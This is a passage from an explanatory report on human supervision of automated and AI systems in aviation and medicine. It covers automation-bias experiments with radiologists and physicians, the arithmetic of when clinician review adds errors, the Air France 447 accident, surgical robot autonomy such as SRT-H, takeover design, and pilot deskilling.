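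Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward again if the pilot only pulls them back, so the pilot also has to disconnect the autothrottle. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step. Of the four who included it, one didn't know why it was necessary. Some pilots said afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand, but they would have had to expect the levers to move.

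Later the researchers cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that some of its markings disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to realise the signal was gone, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time this precisely. They concluded that removing a marking is a poor way to indicate a fault, which is also a good reason to be wary of any hospital device whose only sign of failure is a number or light disappearing.

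Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. An airline watching them on ordinary flights would have seen little wrong. Experience helped with some tasks but made a major difference to only three of the planned ones. Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target but forgot to switch on the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. A later simulator study of the more advanced Airbus A320 found that pilots still made mode errors and the automation still surprised them.

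Such errors can be fatal. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, described the loss of Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983. The pilots probably did not recognise that the autopilot was still holding a compass heading and had not switched to the planned route. The aircraft strayed into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down. The syringe pump that changed its units from hours to minutes after a restart created the same kind of problem, because it was working as designed but in a mode that the doctors did not know it was in.

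### Doctors given wrong advice

Experiments suggest that people often follow a machine's mistaken advice even when the decision is theirs. This tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself is called automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the best-known experiment, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

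In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. The table shows the effect of wrong advice in both studies.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms scored correctly, with right and then wrong advice | Brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI and then with a false AI finding |
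|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience gave some protection against wrong advice in both studies. The very experienced readers of brain scans seemed unaffected by it, but there were only three of them. Even the most experienced radiologists scored fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the advice was wrong.

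These readers were shown the advice, whereas a later randomised trial let doctors decide whether to ask for it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes how 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group had access to error-free suggestions, while the other had access to suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial first appeared in 2025 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. As in the gauge experiment, people who had learned that the machine could be wrong were still misled by it.

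Doctors may also be slow to correct their view of an AI system as evidence against it builds up. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which a system misclassified fictitious patients. The physicians had trouble learning from evidence that contradicted the system's classification. This suggests that supervisors may not learn a machine's weaknesses simply by using it.

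There is only weak evidence that explanations help doctors see when a machine's advice is wrong, as designers often hope they will. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reported a 2023 study in which advice from a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the model also gave explanations, the loss was still about nine points. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 medical students and found that misleading explanations made them less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly help. A second opinion would be most useful when an AI output is hard to verify independently, but according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people are more likely to defer to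 the AI in those cases.

Some results are more encouraging. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Members of the public did much worse with such advice, and medical students deferred to it more than the physicians did. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not, and found them nearly indistinguishable. The doctors were evidently not copying what the chatbot wrote, but the comparison does not show whether they would have caught a serious mistake by it.

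All the experiments with wrong advice used far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, because researchers need enough errors to measure. A radiologist who sees 12 wrong suggestions in 40 has more reason to become suspicious than one who sees a single wrong suggestion in a month, so performance in practice could be worse. On the other hand, a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or repeat the scan. The studies show that wrong advice can mislead trained doctors, but their percentages don't estimate how often this happens on a ward.

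### When checking adds errors

Reviewers sometimes reject a machine's advice when it is right, as well as accepting it when it is wrong. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. It also reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who could consult the model therefore failed to use much of what it got right. Models have improved a great deal since then, which makes this failure more important.

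A reviewer who wrongly overrides even a small share of correct outputs can add more errors than they remove. As an invented example, suppose a machine produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 (1%) are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and catches 60 of the errors, leaving 40, but also wrongly overrides 2% of the 9,900 correct outputs, which adds 198 new errors. The total is now 238, more than twice as many as with no review.

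The reviewer in this example accepts 98% of the correct outputs. But there are 99 correct outputs for every wrong one, so the reviewer still overrides more correct outputs than wrong ones. Only 60 of the 258 overrides are justified, fewer than one in four.

The general rule is simple. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review lowers the number of errors only if the errors removed, d × e, exceed the errors added, w × (1 − e). Rearranged, this is

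w < d × e / (1 − e)

With e = 0.01 and d = 0.6, w must be below 0.006 / 0.99, or about 0.6%. The limit becomes stricter as the machine improves:

| Outputs that are wrong | Errors in 10,000 | Errors caught at 60% | Wrongful overrides must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 6.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 0.06% |

The table assumes that the reviewer catches the same share of errors however rare they become. Research on complacency suggests that this share may fall as errors become rarer, which would make the limit stricter.

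The calculation also counts all errors as equally harmful, which is seldom true in medicine. Missing a cancer is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary further test. In the example, review still does more good than harm if an uncaught machine error is more than 198 / 60 = 3.3 times as harmful as a wrongful override. A hospital must therefore decide how to weigh the two kinds of error, and know both of the reviewer's rates, before it can say that checking makes patients safer. Many hospitals will know only how often their staff disagree with the machine, not how often the staff are right when they do.

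False alarms can also lead people to stop using a machine. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used AI that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. Earlier work had found that such systems could produce 26 or 27 false alarms in one examination, though most were brief. Early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert, while mid-career doctors had learned to ignore the false ones. Most of the late-career doctors found the alerts distracting and stopped using the system. The link to age is tentative with so few people, but the interviews show that doctors using the same system can err in opposite directions. A general instruction to "trust the AI less" would therefore be wrong for some of them.

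### The dispute over "clinician in the loop"

Regulators and manufacturers commonly address the risk of AI errors by having a clinician review each output before anyone acts on it. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such review. In *Clinician in the loop*, an essay in The BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) called this a flawed solution that shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. They argued that it assumes clinicians who are already short of time can care for patients and also reliably detect the errors of complex systems whose workings they cannot see.

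In the essay's example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the AI's assessment, the patient may have needless and possibly harmful treatment. A doctor who overrides it must document the reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the AI then turns out to be right, the delay harms the patient and the doctor may be liable.

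In this example, the endocrinologist has noticed the possible error and has good evidence from the scan. However, the doctor would risk liability by overriding the machine but not by accepting its output. The experiments leave out this difference in risk. Better training in spotting errors would not change it. Changing it would take a different division of liability, or a rule protecting doctors who record a reasonable judgement.

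Others have reached similar conclusions. In the Lancet viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) described human oversight as more symbolic reassurance than real protection, because time pressure and automation bias reduce it to cursory approval. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argued from a legal standpoint that giving the physician final responsibility fits modern medicine poorly. Medical Protection (2025), which publishes advice for clinicians, warned in an article on dentistry that treating a human as the ultimate safeguard overestimates how reliable people are. Hardian Health, a consultancy for makers of medical AI, wrote in *Clinician in the AI Loop* that manufacturers often leave it unclear whether the clinician should rely on the output or evaluate the case independently. A clinician who does one can then be blamed for not doing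 the other if an error gets through.

The best reply to this criticism is that much of it is right, but clinician review can still work. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary in which van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen agreed that involving a clinician is not enough for meaningful oversight. They argued that the clinician must also have the knowledge, time, authority and practical means to intervene, and proposed building in these conditions from the time a hospital buys a system until it stops using it. Review can help because clinicians often know things about a patient that the machine does not, as in the dexmedetomidine case.

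The two sides therefore differ mainly over whether hospitals will provide those conditions. Time is the hardest to provide, because saving it is often the reason for buying the AI. If a hospital cannot give reviewers enough time to form a judgement, Toro-Tobon's criticism holds, and the developer should have to show that the system is safe without relying on their review. Review may be worth having where there is enough time, provided it passes the arithmetic test above. It is not yet known whether the formal assignment of responsibility changes doctors' accuracy. A registered trial, *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence*, is designed to test this.

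A more radical proposal is to remove the human. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that the investor Vinod Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and a co-author think AI alone could outperform doctors who use it, so keeping humans in the loop may make care worse. In a survey cited in the same article, 99% of physicians wanted doctors to keep the final authority. The override arithmetic supports Khosla and Emanuel's reasoning for tasks where the machine is very accurate and the reviewer has no extra information. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) also points to AI systems that do better alone at complex medical reasoning than people using them, but adds that such tests do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. On a ward, somebody has to gather the relevant facts that a written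 case already contains, and may discover that the machine was given the wrong ones.

### Making review more useful

Reviewing only selected outputs can reduce the number of errors. Suppose that in the earlier example some signal, such as the machine's own uncertainty, selects 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs, containing 80 of the 100 errors. The same reviewer catches 60% of the 80 errors, which is 48, and wrongly overrides 2% of the 920 correct outputs, which is about 18. The total falls from 100 errors without review to about 70, whereas reviewing everything raised it to 238. The reviewer also has a tenth of the work and sees an error about once every 12 or 13 outputs, which gives more reason to stay alert.

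The weakness is that nobody checks the other 9,000 outputs, which still contain 20 errors. The selection also depends on a signal that identifies errors well, and a machine can be confidently wrong. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, proposed selecting by risk instead. AI could decide routine, low-risk matters alone, make proposals under supervision where the risk is moderate, and only assist a human decision where the risk is high. This directs attention to the patients with most to lose, though not necessarily to the outputs most likely to be wrong. The two methods can be combined.

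Hardian Health describes a radiology tool, made by Oxipit, that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from the radiologists' list. People regularly audit a sample of its reports. Without this audit, no one would learn that the machine had begun to miss disease. Oxipit was Hardian's client, so Hardian's praise for the tool is not independent, but the arrangement shows what selective review looks like in practice.

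Another remedy is for clinicians to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, pointed out that people are more likely to agree with an AI decision if they see it before forming their own. But the machine can still influence clinicians who judge first. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, radiology residents scored mammograms, then saw the AI output and could revise their answers. They changed some scores because the AI output showed something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. So a doctor who agrees with the machine can become more confident without looking at the image again.

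Judging first also takes as long as doing the job without the machine. It is a reasonable rule for a cancer diagnosis, where a second opinion is worth the time, but a poor one for thousands of routine outputs. A nurse whose pump recalculates a dose every few minutes cannot follow it at all.

Better displays take less of the supervisor's time. Barshi recommended that automated systems clearly indicate their current state, any upcoming change, and any condition preventing an expected change. The last of these would have helped the pilots of flight 007 by showing that the autopilot was not following the route, instead of leaving them to infer it from the name of the current mode.

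A display of AI advice can also indicate how far to trust each output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

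The benefit is probably real, but it could be small, and the trial did not test the two parts separately. The traffic light comes from three more models, and if they share ChatGPT's mistake, it may be green for a wrong answer. A doctor short of time will then be even less likely to check that answer.

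## Taking control back from the machine

Taking over from a machine requires more than noticing a fault. The machine may start the takeover, as when an autopilot disconnects, or the person may, as when a nurse stops a pump. In both cases, the person must complete five steps, each of which requires different information.

| Step | What the person has to do | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Realise that the machine has failed, stopped or reached its limit | A signal that stands out from the other alarms |
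| Understand | Work out the state of the patient or aircraft, and of the machine | Current readings and their trend; which readings are reliable; which functions still work |
| Decide | Choose what to do first | The safe limits, the time left and the procedure for this fault |
| Act | Stop the machine, correct it or do the work by hand | Which controls are live, how strongly they respond and who else is using them |
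| Confirm | Check that the action worked | A quick reading that does not depend on the part that failed |

One example is the self-adjusting insulin pump in York's guidance. Its takeover request covers the first step, and its record of recent doses helps with the second. To decide, the nurse must also know how long the patient can safely go without insulin. Before acting, the nurse needs to know whether the pump has stopped or will restart by itself. Confirming requires a blood test on a separate meter, because the pump's sensor may be the part that failed.

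In practice the steps overlap. An aircraft keeps moving while its pilots think, so they have to steady it before they know what is wrong.

### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. BEA, the French accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight in its 2012 final report, using recorders recovered from the Atlantic seabed. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one in the right-hand seat was flying, and the other, who had considerably more experience, was monitoring. A few minutes after the captain left, the aircraft was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed.

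| Time (UTC) | Seconds since disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects with an alarm, followed by the autothrottle. The flying pilot says "I have the controls" and raises the nose. A stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds. He reads out messages from the aircraft's screens, then notices the climb and asks the flying pilot several times to descend. |
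| 2:10:36 | 31 | The left-hand airspeed display becomes correct again. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots and is still climbing. |
| 2:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The flying pilot applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| 2:11:37 | 92 | The monitoring pilot takes control. The flying pilot takes it back almost at once, without saying so. |
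| 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 2:12:02 | 117 | The pilots say they have no valid displays. About 15 seconds later the flying pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again. |
| 2:14:17 | 252 | Warnings sound that the aircraft is close to the surface. |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board. |

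The crew noticed the disconnection immediately because it set off a loud alarm, but the false airspeed readings that caused it were much harder to notice. The pilots therefore knew that they had to fly the aircraft but did not know why.

The first failure was in handling the aircraft, before anyone had diagnosed the problem. BEA called the flying pilot's nose-up inputs abrupt and excessive for that altitude, and attributed them partly to surprise and lack of practice. It judged that the situation called for moderate inputs, mainly to keep the wings level. Without reliable airspeed, the flight computers had also switched to a backup mode that still tended to hold the aircraft level but no longer prevented a stall. In this mode, the aircraft rolled in response to the sidestick in a way the pilot was not used to.

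The crew then lost track of what was happening and never worked it out. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but they displayed no message saying so. Instead, the screens listed the consequences and showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested to the pilots that the danger was flying too fast. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars showing the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and reappeared several times, and at one point it indicated that the nose should go up.

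Neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, so the crew had no shared plan. When the monitoring pilot asked for a descent, the nose came down a little. He probably took this to mean his colleague was correcting the problem, and he went back to looking for the fault. He could not easily see what his colleague was doing with the sidestick.

The stall warning made it even harder to tell whether an action had worked. The computers were designed to reject the readings behind the warning when measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning then went silent, even in a deep stall. Lowering the nose, the right action, brought the warning back. BEA found that at least twice the pilot flying seemed to respond by raising the nose again, which silenced it.

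Both co-pilots held the required licences, but they had not trained at high altitude in hand flying or in using the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Their stall practice came from basic training and one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they were expecting the warning. The margin before a stall is much smaller in high-altitude cruise. They had practised with false airspeeds in a simulator a few months before the accident, but without the stream of messages that the real failure produced. Their airline had also not prepared them to work as two co-pilots without a captain.

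The recorders show what the pilots did, but BEA had to infer why. It gave several possible reasons for the persistent nose-up inputs, including the flying pilot's earlier wish to climb, but could not choose between them. Its comparison with other flights is better supported. None of the crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had carried out the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all of those who heard a stall warning had considered it irrelevant. Because those aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths, the airline, manufacturer and authorities went on treating the procedure as an adequate safeguard. A hospital can make the same mistake if it counts takeovers that ended well without checking whether staff used the planned response.

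### What more automation does to a takeover

People can find it difficult to take over from automation after a period of watching it, which researchers call the "out-of-the-loop" problem. A single accident cannot show whether a more involved crew would have coped better, so researchers test this in experiments by giving people different amounts of automation and then making it fail.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied how people take back control, using a navigation task in which an expert system (a program that applies stored rules) could help make the decisions. When the program failed, people who had left more of the decisions to it took longer to decide on their own, and they also understood the situation less well. People who had kept some part in the decisions were less affected. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was the change from actively working something out to passively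 receiving it.

Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. As automation increased, routine performance improved and, less consistently, workload fell. When the automation failed, people with more of it performed worse and were less aware of what was happening. These harms seemed most likely once the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. An insulin pump that sets the dose itself would therefore be riskier in this respect than one that estimates the patient's needs and leaves the nurse to set the dose.

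Eighteen experiments are few for such varied tasks, and most were simulations in which the researchers planned the failures, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. They also do not show that less automation is safer overall, because that depends on how often the machine fails and how bad a failed takeover is.

As an invented example, suppose that surgeons make 10 routine errors per 1,000 operations with modest automation and 4 with heavy automation. In both cases the machine fails once per 1,000 operations, and the surgeon mishandles the takeover 20% of the time with modest automation and 50% of the time with heavy automation. The expected totals are 10.2 and 4.5 errors, so heavy automation is better if all errors are equally harmful. But it prevents 6 routine errors and adds 0.3 failed takeovers, so it is worse if a failed takeover does more than 20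 times (6 / 0.3) as much harm as a routine error. That is quite possible if the routine errors are untidy stitches and a failed takeover results in an uncontrolled bleed.

### How much surgical robots do by themselves

Most surgical robots never take control, so surgeons have had little to take back so far. *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used autonomy scale that Yang and colleagues based on the levels for self-driving cars.

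| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Controls everything |
| 1: assistance | Steadies, guides or limits the movement | Keeps continuous control |
| 2: task autonomy | Performs a set task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task and can stop it |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Chooses or approves the plan |
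| 4: high autonomy | Makes decisions during the operation | Supervises |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

Takeover becomes a real problem at Level 2, where the surgeon first hands control to the robot. At roughly Level 3, the robot starts choosing the action, and Onnasch and colleagues associated this change with the most harm when automation fails.

Most commercial systems are still at Level 0, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. But the boundary with Level 1 is loose. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes most current robots as keeping the surgeon in control while adding help such as tremor suppression, which would count as Level 1 assistance.

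A few established machines do much more by themselves, and Battaglia and colleagues give as examples ROBODOC, used in orthopaedic surgery, and CyberKnife, which delivers radiation. They distinguish automatic behaviour, which follows a fixed plan, from autonomous behaviour, which changes in response to unexpected events. A surgeon can check a fixed plan beforehand and watch for departures from it, but when an autonomous robot departs from its plan, that may be the correct response. In 2021 they knew of no study that related a robot's level of autonomy to patient outcomes.

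### A robot that clips and cuts

The best-known recent step towards autonomy is SRT-H, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University that controls a da Vinci robot, which surgeons normally operate by hand. Kim, Chen and colleagues (*SRT-H*, 2025) tested it on eight pig gallbladders it had not seen before, all outside the animals' bodies. It succeeded on all eight without human intervention.

The robot performed only the clipping and cutting phase of a gallbladder removal, which consists of 17 tasks such as gripping the gallbladder, placing clips on a tube and cutting between them. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, explains that two AI models divide the work. Every three seconds, one model processes the latest camera images and produces an instruction in words, either the next task or a correction. The other turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement.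 The robot paused for people to load clips and change tools, and was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

The surgical robot learned from recordings of people operating. According to the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), these people sometimes deliberately put the robot in a bad situation, such as a missed grip, and then demonstrated how to recover. In one of the site's videos, the robot aims a clip at both tubes instead of one, then corrects itself.

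A recovery like that is hard to supervise because, for a moment, a robot about to correct itself looks the same as one about to clip the wrong tube. A surgeon who steps in every time will interrupt many harmless recoveries, but waiting may leave it too late to prevent a mistake. The model that chose the instructions was right 95% of the time about whether a correction was necessary, but only 70% of the time about which correction to make, so a display of the robot's intended correction would sometimes show the wrong one.

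Eight successes out of eight are also limited evidence of reliability. A robot with a true failure rate of 31% would still succeed eight times in a row about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05), so the trial cannot rule out a rate nearly that high. Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help* reported that the robot coped when the researchers changed its starting position and added blood-like dye. However, the tissue did not bleed or move with breathing. Nobody had to take over, so the experiment provides no evidence about how well a surgeon would do so.

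A later animal experiment gives a better idea of what supervision might involve. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on recordings of a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, then tested it on appendix removals in four live rabbits. The robot completed three of the four operations under the surgeon's supervision.

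The surgeon also had to tell the robot which phase the operation was in, because the software meant to recognise the phase failed with the camera used on the day. In terms of the five steps, this kept the surgeon involved in understanding the state of the operation throughout, which should make a takeover easier. A designer could require this deliberately, but an experiment with only four animals cannot show whether it would help.

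### What a surgeon would need in order to step in

Suppose a surgeon has to take over from a robot like SRT-H between the second clip and the cut. Going by the five steps, the surgeon would need at least:

- the task in progress, and what the robot has already clipped or cut
- its next movement, early enough to stop it
- whether it is correcting a mistake, and how certain it is
- what each instrument is holding, and how tightly
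- a command that keeps the arms still without opening the grippers
- a way to line up the hand controls with the instruments before they go live, so that the arms do not jump

SRT-H already has some of this. It produces its instructions in words, which a screen could display, and it accepts spoken corrections such as "move the left arm a bit to the left". A spoken correction lets the surgeon help without taking over completely, but it is too slow when an artery is bleeding.

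Cho and colleagues reviewed the methods that let surgeons monitor, verify and intervene in robotic operations on bones and the nervous system. Some of the most discouraging results concern verification. Before cutting, a robot has to match its map of the patient to the actual body, a step called registration. If the match is wrong, the robot will cut in the wrong place, yet most current systems do not check the match independently. In earlier studies by Cho and colleagues, people judging the match from images could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not reliably enough to depend on. An automatic check developed by another group failed in over 6% of cases, even in the application it was designed for.

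Results for shared control are more promising. In one study of drilling holes for spinal screws, the surgeon and robot shared control while the surgeon received a visual overlay and force feedback through the handle. This system did better than either the surgeon or the robot alone. Cho and colleagues warn that laboratory results may not carry over to an operating theatre, where people behave differently because more is at stake.

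The team also has to know who is taking over. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) predicts that surgeons will move towards supervision while scrub nurses oversee assisting robots. It also warns of confusion about who is in charge when decisions come from an AI model. On Air France 447, two trained pilots took control from each other without announcing it. An operating team should agree beforehand who may stop the robot, who then takes the controls and what words they will use.

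### Choosing how the machine lets go

As with the pump failures, the person has to finish before harm occurs. If t is the time needed for the five steps, w the warning before the machine lets go, and h the time for which the patient stays safe afterwards, then

t ≤ w + h

An earlier warning or a safe holding state gives the person more time to take over, while practice and better displays reduce the time they need. A gradual transfer can do both to some extent, because the person begins the steps while the machine is still helping. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected with almost no warning, and 46 seconds later the aircraft was approaching a stall.

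| Design | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | The problem builds up slowly, as with drifting blood sugar | Sudden failures give no warning, and false alarms teach people to ignore it |
| Gradual transfer | The machine can tell that it is becoming less certain | People may not know which parts they now control |
| Safe holding state | The patient can wait while someone diagnoses the fault | Holding still may itself cause harm |
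| Rehearsed emergency drill | The response is short and the same for many faults | It fades without practice, and a familiar scenario does not prepare people for surprise |

*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes a method of gradual transfer used in soft-tissue surgery, which blends the surgeon's control with the robot's according to how certain the system is. In a test of this method that Cho and colleagues cite, the operator spent less time working than under purely manual control. The method depends on the robot estimating its uncertainty accurately. If the robot is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low, it will keep control when the surgeon should take over.

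Partial automation can also mislead the person taking over. The flight director on Air France 447 stayed on after the autopilot disconnected. BEA thought its reappearing bars probably influenced the pilot who was flying, and questioned whether such guidance should come back by itself. A surgical robot that gives the surgeon control of its arms but leaves its planned path on the screen could mislead the surgeon in the same way if the plan was wrong.

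A holding state combined with a short drill is the most dependable response to a sudden failure, because neither requires the machine to predict the failure. The drill should come before diagnosis and be safe for most causes. For example, pilots with no airspeed reading can hold a known nose angle and thrust. Surgeons already practise emergency undocking, but if they always know when it is coming, they rehearse only the last steps. The BEA made the same criticism of simulator sessions in which pilots knew the scenarios in advance.

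Stopping a machine is dangerous when it supplies something the patient cannot do without, as a ventilator does, or a pump delivering a drug that keeps up blood pressure. Some of these drugs wear off within minutes, so it may be better for the pump to sound an alarm and continue at the last safe rate than to stop, unless the rate itself is wrong. A nurse who stops the pump needs a replacement ready first.

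In surgery, the danger of stopping a robot depends on what its instruments are doing. If an arm is gripping a bleeding vessel, opening the gripper could do more harm than the fault itself. Freezing the arm can also be unsafe, because the tissue moves with each breath and can tear against a rigid tool. An instrument designed to burn tissue should lose power immediately, whatever the arms do.

A single "stop" button may therefore not suit every function. Yee and colleagues controlled the electric current separately from the robot's movement, so the surgeon could withhold the current without stopping the arms. The current could flow only if the robot's request was strong enough and came twice in a row, the cutting instrument's jaws were closed, the system was armed and an operator's interlock allowed it. Before buying a machine, a hospital should ask what each stop control does to the drug,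 the grip, the movement and the power, and then test the controls on a dummy patient.

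## Keeping the skills that automation leaves unused

A takeover succeeds only if the person can still do the machine's job. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that people who mostly watch a machine would lose manual skill and knowledge, a loss now called deskilling. Researchers have since found signs of it in airline pilots and in doctors who use AI to find growths in the bowel, but the loss depends on the skill and on how recently the person has practised it.

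### Hand skills and thinking skills

Flying without automation takes hand skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, and thinking skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering the next step and recognising a faulty instrument. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand skills had lasted surprisingly well, but their thinking skills had deteriorated significantly.

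Airline pilots who use automation still fly, so they might keep both kinds of skill by watching the computers closely and sometimes switching them off. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours. Each pilot flew a simulator for about five hours with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

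All 16 pilots had practised hand flying thoroughly in their original training. Only two said they still practised, at least sometimes, with both the autopilot and the flight director off. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight management system. The table gives their error rates on these tasks.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| **Hand flying on arrival, without autopilot or flight director** | |
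| Staying on course | 2% (1 of 48) |
| Keeping within 10 knots of the assigned speed | 15% (7 of 48) |
| Keeping within 300 feet of the assigned altitude | 10% (5 of 48) |
| **Navigating without the flight management system** | |
| Tuning a radio beacon | 6% (1 of 16) |
| Keeping to the assigned altitude | 16% (5 of 32) |
| Keeping above the minimum altitude on the approach | 19% (3 of 16) |
| Setting the final approach course | 25% (4 of 16) |
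| Flying the right heading after abandoning the landing | 38% (6 of 16) |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 44% (7 of 16) |

With the autopilot on, the same pilots missed 8% of the assigned speeds and 2% of the altitudes on arrival, so hand flying was somewhat worse but rarely far off. The exception was the climb after an abandoned landing, where they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other. (The paper's table links the higher figure to flying without the flight director, while its text links it to flying with it.)

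The navigation errors were more serious. The pilots could still operate the old equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four of them read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of such failures.

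| What failed | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot's altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left the assigned altitude |
| The pilot's heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left the assigned heading |
| All airspeed displays | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning |

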